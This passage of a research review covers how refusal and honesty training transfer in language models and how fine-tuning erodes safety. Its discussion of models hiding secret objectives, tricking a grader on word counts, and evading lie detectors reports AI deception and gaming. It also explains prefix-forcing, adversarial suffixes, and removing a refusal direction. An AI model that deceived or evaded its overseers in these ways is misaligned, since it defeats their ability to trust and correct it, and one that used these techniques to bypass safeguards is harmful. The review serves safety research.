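$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<k})\big),$$

the divergence between the safety-trained and base models' probabilities for the next token, given the request $x$ and the harmful answer so far.

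This shortcut is possible because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the whole answer's probability is 0.0009, and the model looks safe. But if someone supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.9.

Ordinary training does little to fix this. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes the text that follows such an opening.

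Qi and colleagues therefore created the missing examples from 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal, half the time at the start of its response and half the time after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers, to keep its other behaviour stable. The table gives the share of harmful answers when the researchers forced the first tokens of the model's response.

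| Forced harmful tokens | Original model (%) | Retrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

The divergence from the base model also grew at later positions, and the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The training covered every depth in the table, so these figures show that the model learned what it was trained to do. The evidence for transfer comes from two other attacks. Adversarial suffixes, strings of text optimized to make a model comply, succeeded on 18.4% of requests, down from 36.5%. Varying the sampling settings succeeded on 11.3%, down from 54.9%. Both attacks usually work by getting the model past its opening refusal, so a model that can refuse later should resist them better.

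A tangent kernel treats a request with no answer and the same request followed by 20 tokens of a harmful answer as different inputs. A small kernel value between them would have predicted the original weakness. The spectrum over ordinary safety data could not have revealed this weakness, because those data contain no partial harmful answers.

### One direction or several

Interpretability researchers have found that refusal has a simple internal structure. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) reviews this work. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found one direction in each model's activations that strongly controlled refusal. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) argued that several directions control refusal and together form a cone. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi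 Amiri, 2026) defines such a cone as all combinations of a few basic directions with non-negative weights, and reports that the cone shifts when later training erodes refusal.

Jain and colleagues studied how this kind of structure arises during training. They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object, as in "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb". Neither part alone made an input unsafe. Safety fine-tuning taught small transformers to output a "null" token for unsafe combinations and to carry out the task for safe ones.

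After this training, the leading direction in the activations of unsafe inputs accounted for about 62% of their variance, compared with only 12% for the leading direction of safe inputs. This spectral measurement distinguishes the two groups sharply, but the choice of training targets may explain the difference. Every unsafe input had the same correct output, so training did not reward the model for keeping unsafe inputs distinct. Stock refusals in language models are nearly as uniform. If this explanation is right, researchers could have predicted a low-dimensional refusal from the training targets without computing a spectrum. Safe-completion training, which rewards varied answers, should also produce more dimensions, and comparing the two kinds of training would test this.

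Jain and colleagues imitated mismatched generalization by giving the model new task symbols that meant the same as familiar ones but never appeared in the safety data. When inputs with these symbols got past the safety training, the weight change from that training barely acted on them. A low-dimensional refusal response therefore did not guarantee that every unsafe input would trigger it.

### Which weights carry refusal

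Other studies locate refusal in the weights. According to Zong and colleagues, Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024) used pruning to find the parts of a model that matter for safety, and concluded that they made up about 3% of the parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, that is still 210 million. A small share of the weights is also different from a small number of directions, because a single direction in activation space can depend on weights throughout the model.

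Zong and colleagues copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without safety training. For their larger test, they selected 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately.

| Transplanted weights | Harmful requests refused, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
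|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Best single MLP block (layers 8 to 11) | 13 | 1 |
| Best six of seven MLP blocks | 64 | 23 |

In total, MLP weights clearly matter more to refusal than attention weights. But these models have several times as many MLP weights, so this does not show that the average MLP weight matters more.

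The evidence for the middle layers is weaker. Zong and colleagues searched for the best combination of MLP blocks on three benchmarks with two pairs of models, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. A secondary count of other safe answers decided two of the searches, because no single block produced any refusals in one and five blocks tied in the other. On the larger test, the best block restored 13 refusals and the second best, near the end of the model, restored 11. The second half of the network restored more refusals than the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11. For the other pair of models, the first half did better on two of the three benchmarks.

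Together, the blocks also restored more refusals than the sum of what they restored separately. Layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals alone, and adding a block that restored at most 7 alone brought the total to 29. A threshold could produce this effect even if each block adds a fixed amount to a refusal score. If the score must reach 0.7 for the model to refuse, two blocks that each add 0.4 cause a refusal only when combined. Measuring the log-odds of refusal instead of counting refusals would show how much of the effect comes from the threshold. Neither measure would show whether refusal transfers, because Zong and colleagues chose only requests that the safety-trained model already refused.

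### Does a single direction help transfer or removal?

A low-dimensional mechanism could help refusal spread to new prompts, or it could make refusal easy to remove. A simple kernel calculation suggests that it does both, for the prompts that activate it. Suppose the refusal score is

$$f(x)=w\,s(x),$$

where $s(x)$ is the size of a prompt's activation along the refusal direction and $w$ is how strongly later layers respond to it. If training changes only $w$, the tangent kernel is $K(x',x)=s(x')\,s(x)$.

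Let $s$ be 2 for a familiar harmful request, 1.5 for its translation and 0.2 for its past-tense version. Training that raises the familiar request's score by 4 raises the translation's by 3 and the past-tense version's by 0.4. Later training that lowers the familiar request's score by 4 lowers the other two by the same 3 and 0.4. Both rounds of training therefore change the translation's score three-quarters as much as the original's and barely change the past-tense version's.

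Suppose the past-tense version uses a second refusal direction and has no component along the first. Neither training on familiar requests nor later training that weakened the first direction would change its score. Several directions can therefore make refusal harder to remove, but they also require training data that covers each one.

This is an interpretation, and real training is more complicated because it also changes $s$, the extent to which each prompt activates the direction. But it fits another result from Jain and colleagues. When they scaled up the weight change from supervised safety training, the model became more resistant to jailbreaks and still performed well on safe inputs. A larger $w$ would have this effect if jailbreaks activated the refusal mechanism weakly, with a small but positive $s$, but would do nothing if they didn't activate it at all.

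The value of $s(x)$ on unfamiliar prompts is more useful to a forecaster than the number of refusal directions. Once the refusal direction exists, a developer can measure $s(x)$ for any prompt they already have. Before safety training, they would have to estimate which prompts will activate the direction, which is the original problem of predicting transfer.

### Training on trick questions

The most unexpected positive transfer comes from data mostly unrelated to safety. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 72,000 "cunning" questions from posts on Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd logic. One asks whether staying up late makes life longer, since it gives you more waking hours. The researchers suspected that a model which learned to look past misleading wording would also notice a harmful request disguised by an innocent setting.

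The experiment used *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The copy was given notes explaining the trap in each question. The model being trained was given only the question and wrote its own answer, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the copy's. Some models then went through ordinary safety fine-tuning on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, none of which were jailbreaks.

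The table averages the results for three models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B). The first three columns show the percentage of unsafe or controversial answers to three sets of disguised or persistent harmful requests.

| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 80.7 | 61.3 | 4.3 |
| Trick questions | 40.0 | 61.0 | 57.3 | 2.8 |
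| Safety | 30.4 | 74.0 | 55.7 | 6.9 |
| Trick questions, then safety | 19.7 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 8.5 |

On WildJailbreak, trick questions alone helped more than safety training alone. Across all nine combinations of model and benchmark, they lowered the rate by an average of 9.2 points without safety training and 12.0 points when safety training followed. Every combination improved in the second comparison. The trick questions also reduced refusals of harmless requests when used alone, so a general tendency to refuse cannot explain the 9.2-point drop.

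The benefit shrank with a stronger safety method that included reinforcement learning. The average rate of unsafe or controversial answers fell from 17.4% to 15.1%, and two of the nine combinations got worse.

The experiment has important gaps. Wang and colleagues ran each kind of training once per model, so the differences include an unknown amount of random variation. They did not test whether the same amount of self-distillation on ordinary questions would also have helped. They also classed 681 of the trick questions as related to safety, which is under 1% of the total but equal to more than a quarter of the number of harmful requests in the safety dataset. Repeating the training without those questions would show how much of the transfer came from unrelated data.

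The models' written reasoning also fits the proposed explanation only partly. Among the models with safety training, those that had first seen trick questions were no better at working out what a disguised request meant (the rate changed by between −1.9 and 1.1 points), but they were 14 to 16 points more likely to apply a safety rule before they began planning a harmful answer. The trick questions seem to have changed how the models used their understanding of the request more than the understanding itself.

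Wang and colleagues offer a theory of when this kind of transfer should happen. They treat a model's representation of a prompt as the sum of two linear parts, one for the meaning of the task and one for surface features such as wording. A disguise keeps the meaning and changes the surface. Under their assumptions, the average shift $D$ that a disguise causes in the representation satisfies

$$D\le\rho\left[\frac{\cos\alpha}{g}\sqrt{\frac{E}{\mu}}+L\sin\alpha\right].$$

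Here $\rho$ is the size of the surface change, and $\alpha$ is the angle between that change and the surface directions that vary across the kinds of trick question. The term $E$ is the model's error in recovering the meaning of the trick questions, and $\mu$ is a minimum amount of variation in those meanings. The quantity $g^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that records how surface features vary between kinds of trick question, restricted to the directions that vary. The term $L$ is the model's sensitivity to surface directions that the training did not cover.

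Suppose $\rho$, $g$ and $\mu$ are all 1, $E$ is 0.01 and $L$ is 2. If the training covered the disguise completely, $\alpha$ is 0 and the shift is at most 0.1. If $\alpha$ is 60 degrees, this limit rises to 1.78, almost all of it from the part of the disguise that the training didn't cover. The training spectrum affects the limit through $g$, but it doesn't determine $\alpha$.

Wang and colleagues estimated none of these quantities and treat the theory as a qualitative explanation, but their results suggest a way to test it. Without safety training, the trick questions lowered the rate by 19.7 points on WildJailbreak and by only 4.0 points on each of the other two benchmarks. If overlap explains the transfer, the disguises in WildJailbreak should lie closer to the surface directions that the trick questions cover than those in the other benchmarks do. A researcher could estimate these angles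 on the original models before training. If the angles for WildJailbreak were not the smallest, that would count against the explanation.

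## How far does honesty training transfer?

Honesty training can transfer to very different tasks. In one experiment, a model trained to admit mistakes in school-level quizzes later revealed secret goals it had been told to hide. Other experiments found much smaller gains, and some of the gains may have causes other than honesty. The closest spectral evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. The geometry of these probes explains where they transfer, but nobody has used it to predict the effect of training.

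### Truthfulness, honesty and admission

A model is *truthful* if what it says is true, and *honest* if it says what it represents as true. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest but untruthful when it answers "Sydney", and truthful but dishonest when it answers "Canberra" only to please the user. *Admitting misconduct* when asked is a separate matter, since a model could lie first and confess afterwards.

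Improving a model's accuracy need not improve its honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured the two separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models of the time scored well on truthfulness benchmarks but still often lied under pressure.

A researcher can't label an answer as honest without knowing what the model believes. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) surveyed seven families of models trained to lie and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Training that makes these models say true things again may therefore be restoring their knowledge rather than making them more honest.

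### Training on true answers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, fine-tuned the Alpaca model on 80% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They tested it on the other 20% and on 83 misconception questions from another benchmark, BigBench. The table gives the percentage of answers that the researchers themselves judged truthful.

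| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, unseen questions | BigBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 15.2 | 45.3 |

The gain on TruthfulQA is unlikely to come from new facts, because knowing that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help with a question about climate. Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of question that the researchers left out of training. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, and a model could learn to answer "no" more often without becoming more truthful in general. The gain on BigBench was only 5 points, within the margin of error of about 10. Training on false answers lowered the BigBench score by 24 points, so the evidence is better that untruthfulness transfers than that truthfulness does.

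Joshi and colleagues think that models learn a "truthful persona" from pretraining, because reliable sources share features such as a formal style. They tested this with small transformers trained on equations from invented sources. The transformers extended a source's truthfulness to operations they had not seen it use, but only if the pretraining data contained a group of sources that were reliable across all operations. A persona would be a feature shared by otherwise unrelated questions, so it would raise the kernel between them.

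### Training models to admit errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a factual question and then correctly said whether its answer was true. Half the answers were false. They then gave the fine-tuned model long tasks with a second objective, such as passing on a user's location, and told it never to disclose that objective.

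When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and made false confessions in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. In response to follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. The model still pursued the secret objectives as often as before.

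Two variations help explain the transfer. In the first, the researchers trained only on the admissions and supplied the false answers as text. Questioning then recovered no details on any task. GPT-4.1 was already 99% accurate at judging its earlier answers in this format, so the training had little to correct. In the second, they trained it only to give false answers, which lowered that accuracy to 72%.

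This fits the one-step kernel equation, which multiplies the kernel by the size of the correction on the training example. If those accuracies were the model's probabilities of the right reply, the correction would be 0.01 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. Training on behaviour the model already has will transfer almost nothing, however large the kernel between a quiz and a secret objective.

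The other variation used hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the transfer disappeared when the training labels matched the facts, but much of it returned when they matched the model's mistaken beliefs. This is unusually direct evidence that the training taught honesty rather than accuracy.

Weaker obedience may also have contributed. The model had to disobey its instructions to confess, and it also became less likely in general to follow system instructions over conflicting user instructions, doing so 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li, Phuong and Tan doubt that this is the main cause, but they recommend tests in which the model can answer honestly without disobeying an instruction. The prompt also stated the objectives, and the model might be less able to report goals it had acquired through training.

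*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, 2025) added confessions to ordinary reinforcement learning. After answering, the model reported whether it had complied with its instructions, and a language-model judge rewarded accurate reports. Confessions improved somewhat in situations unlike those in training, but the original model already confessed fairly well. The researchers found no cases, before or after training, in which the model deliberately left misconduct out of its report, so the gain may come from more thorough reports.

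In a separate experiment, their model learned to trick a weak grader about how many words it had written, while its confessions of this became almost perfectly reliable. This is a better test because the training rewarded both a deceptive answer and an honest confession. But the researchers did not repeat the training without rewarding confession, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Honesty under pressure

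In 2025, Anthropic compared methods of improving honesty on 32 deliberately dishonest models. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, the best single method was fine-tuning on honest responses to prompts that encourage deception. The training data was unrelated to the test situations, yet the average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Anthropic also tried to make models always honest in a specially marked part of the response. None of the attempts did better than ordinary honesty training, and models still lied about the same things in the marked part.

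*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models artificially made to lie. The models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. General honesty training, with no data on censored subjects, raised the share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed over ten responses from 26% to 73%.

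Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, also made the models more truthful, although less so. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because any further training erodes the censorship. But training on the same chat questions with answers from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, reduced honesty, so the content of the answers matters too. No method removed all the false statements.

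Two other studies from 2026 found less transfer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that a model's lying rate in business dialogues fell from 21% before honesty training to 17–18% afterward, in situations not covered by the training. *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are* reports that training models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually had nearly the same effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on false statements that contradicted a model's knowledge led to little dishonesty elsewhere.

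The amount of dishonesty to correct may explain part of this variation. Honesty training has less to correct in a model that lies 21% of the time than in one that always denies its secret objective. However, the studies used different models, data and tests, and none measured a kernel.

### Do truth directions carry over?

A linear *probe* is a list of weights $w$ that turns an activation into a score. Researchers train it on activations from true and false statements, and call $w$ a truth direction if the score separates the two. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe almost always scores false statements higher.

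*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reviews earlier research on truth directions. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found truth directions that carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Bürger and colleagues (2024) studied why probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" fail on negated ones. They found two directions: a general one on which true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they are negated, and a *polarity* direction whose sign flips when the sentence contains "not".

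A calculation like the one for the toy model of refusal shows what should happen. Let the general direction have strength $g$ and the polarity direction strength $h$. In training without negations the two always agree, so the smallest weights that fit the data use both. A true statement then scores 1 if affirmative and

$$\frac{g-h}{g+h}$$

if negated. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the general direction explained about 0.1 of the truth-related variance and the polarity direction about 0.38. Using these as the strengths gives −0.58, so the probe should be wrong about negated statements. In layer 12 each explained about 0.33, which gives 0. In later layers the general direction dominates, and the score should be positive.

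The measurements match this pattern. Probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, while probes from the middle layers transferred well. Here the relative variance of two directions determines transfer, as spectral theory would suggest. But finding those directions required labelled statements with and without negation, so this too explains the result only after the fact.

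Probes also transferred poorly to harder tasks. In layer 25, a probe trained on single-step sums scored 0.96 on facts about cities, but a probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so those lists had a usable truth direction that differed from the one for two cities. Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model whether a statement was correct made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones. Their harder statements were longer, so length may account for some of the failures.

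These directions are not just artefacts of the probing method. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports AUROCs of 1.0 for probes on the pretrained model, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 on a model with random weights. But a probe can still detect something other than truth. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* reports that all five linear probes it tested gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

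Good transfer can also be misleading. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes probes on five models fine-tuned to answer incorrectly. In four of them, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored above 0.99 on a different benchmark. The probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning, which would be present on both benchmarks.

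### Predicting which probes transfer

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test of an eigenvector-based prediction about honesty in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction, and for several kinds of lying. Most probes transferred well between the five kinds of truth but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on statements made when the user expected falsehoods. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so there was a general direction that training on single datasets did not find.

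To predict how a probe $w_A$ from one dataset would do on another, the researchers compared it with that dataset's own probe, $w_B$. They used a version of cosine similarity weighted by the activation covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}} .$$

If the probes have components $a_i$ and $b_i$ along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the numerator is $\sum_i\lambda_i a_i b_i$, so agreement along a high-variance direction counts for more. For the cloud of points with variances of 9 and 1, the probes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a weighted cosine of $4/5=0.8$.

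The weighted cosine, which uses both eigenvalues and directions, predicted transfer far better than the ordinary cosine, which uses only directions. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Each dataset's own probe was almost perfect, so its scores nearly reproduced the labels, and any probe whose scores correlate with those scores must also do well. The method also cannot forecast transfer to a new kind of lie, because training $w_B$ requires labelled examples of that lie, and anyone who has those can test $w_A$ on them directly.

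### Why a probe can transfer when training does not

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but training transfers only if the same weights control how the model uses that information on different topics. Let $t(x)$ be 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and suppose a probe reads $t$ perfectly on every topic. The model's tendency to assert the statement is $w_1t(x)$ in geography and $w_2t(x)$ in politics. No weight affects both, so the tangent kernel between the topics is zero, and honesty training on geography leaves politics unchanged. If both topics used a single weight, the training would transfer fully, but the probe's AUROC would still be 1.

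Censored models show that a model can represent the truth without stating it. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on unrelated factual statements, and the probes could distinguish the models' true answers about censored subjects from their false ones, even though the models still gave the false answers.

Changing activations along a truth direction tests more directly whether the model uses that direction. When Ying and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B, most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, but the general direction slightly reduced it. *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* reports the opposite for a single honesty direction taken from an aligned model. Steering along it raised honesty on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%, and from 46.2% to 79.4% in models with emergent misalignment.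 Some general directions can evidently change behaviour, but steering changes activations on every prompt, whereas the effects of training would have to carry over to prompts that weren't used in training.

Post-training can also move the directions. Ying and colleagues found that probes for most other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version, so a forecast from the base model's geometry would have been too optimistic.

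Training against a probe can make a model better at evading it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) used a lie detector to help label training data. Some of the resulting models evaded the detector and deceived users more than 85% of the time. A more sensitive detector, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, could produce honest models instead.

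### Where honesty falls among the eigenfunctions

Honesty should be harder than refusal for a kernel method to learn. The reasons below are interpretation, since no one has computed the eigenfunctions of an honesty target in a language model.

A response is honest when it matches what the model believes. Let $b$ be 1 if the model believes a claim and −1 if it doesn't, and let $a$ be 1 if the response affirms the claim and −1 if it denies it, so an honest response has $ab=1$. If the activations contain $a$ and $b$ only as separate features, honesty is a product of two features, and products tend to have smaller eigenvalues than single features. For example, if each feature has a variance of 0.1 and the kernel's constants are 1, a single feature has an eigenvalue of 0.1 and the product has an eigenvalue of 0.01. At the threshold $\kappa=0.1$ from the earlier worked example, kernel regression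 would learn 50% of a target that depends on a single feature but only 9% of one that depends on the product.

Pretraining can remove this disadvantage by building a single feature for "this statement is true". The probe results suggest that this happens for simple facts, and less reliably for statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic. Honesty training should therefore transfer best among simple facts. The honest answer also depends on what a model knows, so two models with the same kernel can have different targets for honesty training.

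Honest answers also vary in wording from question to question, without the stock phrases that give refusals similar gradients. This should lower the kernel between honest answers and spread the target over many weaker modes. The quiz conversations of Li, Phuong and Tan did not have this problem because every admission began with "Yes" or "No". That may be why 770 examples were enough, and why questioning worked best when it opened with a multiple-choice question. If this explanation is right, repeating the experiment with varied, free-form admissions should produce less transfer.

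The damage from labelling errors depends on whether they are random. If 10% of labels coded as 1 and −1 are flipped at random, every component of the target shrinks by 20% and the labels gain noise with a variance of 0.36, which more data can average out. Labelling by the facts instead of the model's beliefs causes a systematic error wherever the model is confidently wrong. This error has its own components along the eigenfunctions, so more data would train the model to reproduce it more closely.

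## Can overlap measures forecast the loss of safety?

A model can stop refusing harmful requests when a developer later trains it on something else. Overlap measures compare the directions that the new training uses with those that refusal depends on, because a large overlap is thought to put safety at risk. Several of these measures identify dangerous fine-tuning data to some degree. But many of the results depend on an already fine-tuned model, so they explain the loss of safety better than they forecast it.

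### Two ways to lose safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned chat models on widely used instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, and the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The table gives the percentage of harmful instructions in HEx-PHI that received an unsafe answer.

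| Model | Before | 100 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the damage extended beyond safety.

Emergent misalignment begins with bad data from a narrow field. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice or acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did not change in this way when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

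The loss of safety varies a lot from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code and had a language model score its answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The average score fell from 97 to 80 on a question about making a quick buck, and from 100 to 83 when the user said they were bored. On a question about a dinner party, it fell only from 99.9 to 99.0. A good forecast would therefore have to identify which questions will get more harmful answers, as well as which datasets cause the harm.

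The same process could cause both outcomes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier safety training. Consistent with this view, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on highly rated chemistry answers from an internet forum also caused broad misalignment, although less than fine-tuning on badly rated ones. But erosion alone should leave a model no worse than it was before safety training. On 11 of 24 questions, the model trained on insecure code scored as more harmful than the pretrained model, which had never had safety training. It seems to have learned some new harmful behaviour as well as losing the effects of earlier safety training.

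### How a harmless path can bend

Springer and colleagues first explain why moving the parameters in a random direction would do almost no damage to safety. Refusal is sensitive to parameter changes in relatively few directions, the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix $F$ for safe responses. If $d$ of the $n$ directions are sensitive, about $d/n$ of the squared movement would be in them, or one millionth for 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data often seriously damages safety, so its path can't be random with respect to these directions.

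Their explanation is that the path starts out at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curves towards them. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, $\nabla g$ the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, and $P$ the projection onto the sensitive directions. The theory sets three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
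- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds, with $\|F^{1/2}P(\nabla g)g\|\ge\gamma$.

After a short training time $t$, gradient descent with very small steps has moved the parameters from $\theta_0$ to

$$\theta(t)\approx\theta_0-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g .$$

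The term in $t$ barely touches the sensitive directions, but the term in $t^2$ can point straight into them.

Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, that both start at 0, and only $y$ affects refusals. The fine-tuning loss is $-x-xy$. Its gradient at the start is $(-1,0)$, so training at first increases only $x$. Once $x$ is positive, increasing $y$ also lowers the loss, and $y$ grows as about $t^2/2$, where $t$ is the training time. If the damage to refusals is $4y^2$, doubling the training time from $t=0.1$ to $t=0.2$ increases the damage about 16-fold, from about 0.0001 to 0.0016.

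The general result has the same form. Movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$, and the damage is half its square:

$$\text{damage}\gtrsim\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

If the gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start, as it might for openly harmful data, movement along them grows in proportion to $t$ and the damage in proportion to $t^2$. This damage appears sooner, and a developer could detect it from the initial gradient.

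The fourth-power bound applies only early in training, and even then it leaves out some small terms. One of them subtracts $\varepsilon t$ from the movement, so the bound gives no information before $t=2\varepsilon/\gamma$. Another is an error in the damage formula that grows with the cube of the distance moved. That distance is roughly proportional to $t$, so for small $t$ this error, of order $t^3$, could be larger than the $t^4$ term. The two theorems that Springer and colleagues combine therefore yield a fourth-power bound only when this error is negligible. Because the bound is a lower bound, the actual damage also need not grow 16-fold when training time doubles.

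Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under these conditions, but the third condition already assumes that the path bends the wrong way. Whether it does depends on the dataset. They suggest that developers estimate $\gamma$ before training, but say the second-derivative calculation this requires currently takes too much compute. Their experiments confirm that the Fisher matrix has a few dominant eigenvalues and test whether overlap is associated with harm, but they do not test the fourth-power law.

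The theory also offers a reason why some defences fail. A developer could remove the sensitive component from the fine-tuning updates, but Springer and colleagues argue that curvature bends the path back toward the sensitive directions. In the two-parameter example, removing the $y$ component from every update would prevent all the damage, so that defence fails only if the sensitive directions also rotate during training. Springer and colleagues expect them to rotate, and say that developers would have to keep recalculating them.

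### Scoring the finished weight change

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues computed an *overlap score* for each weight matrix. They took the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning had made, compressed it to a vector $w$ of 4,096 numbers with a random projection, and calculated

$$\text{overlap score}=w^\top F\,w .$$

They used gradients on 100 safe responses to estimate $F$, compressed in the same way. Apart from a factor of one half, the score approximates the damage a small weight change would do. It has the same form as the quantity in the spillover theorem, with refusal as the behaviour at risk.

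They fine-tuned two models on seven datasets. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
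| School mathematics, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
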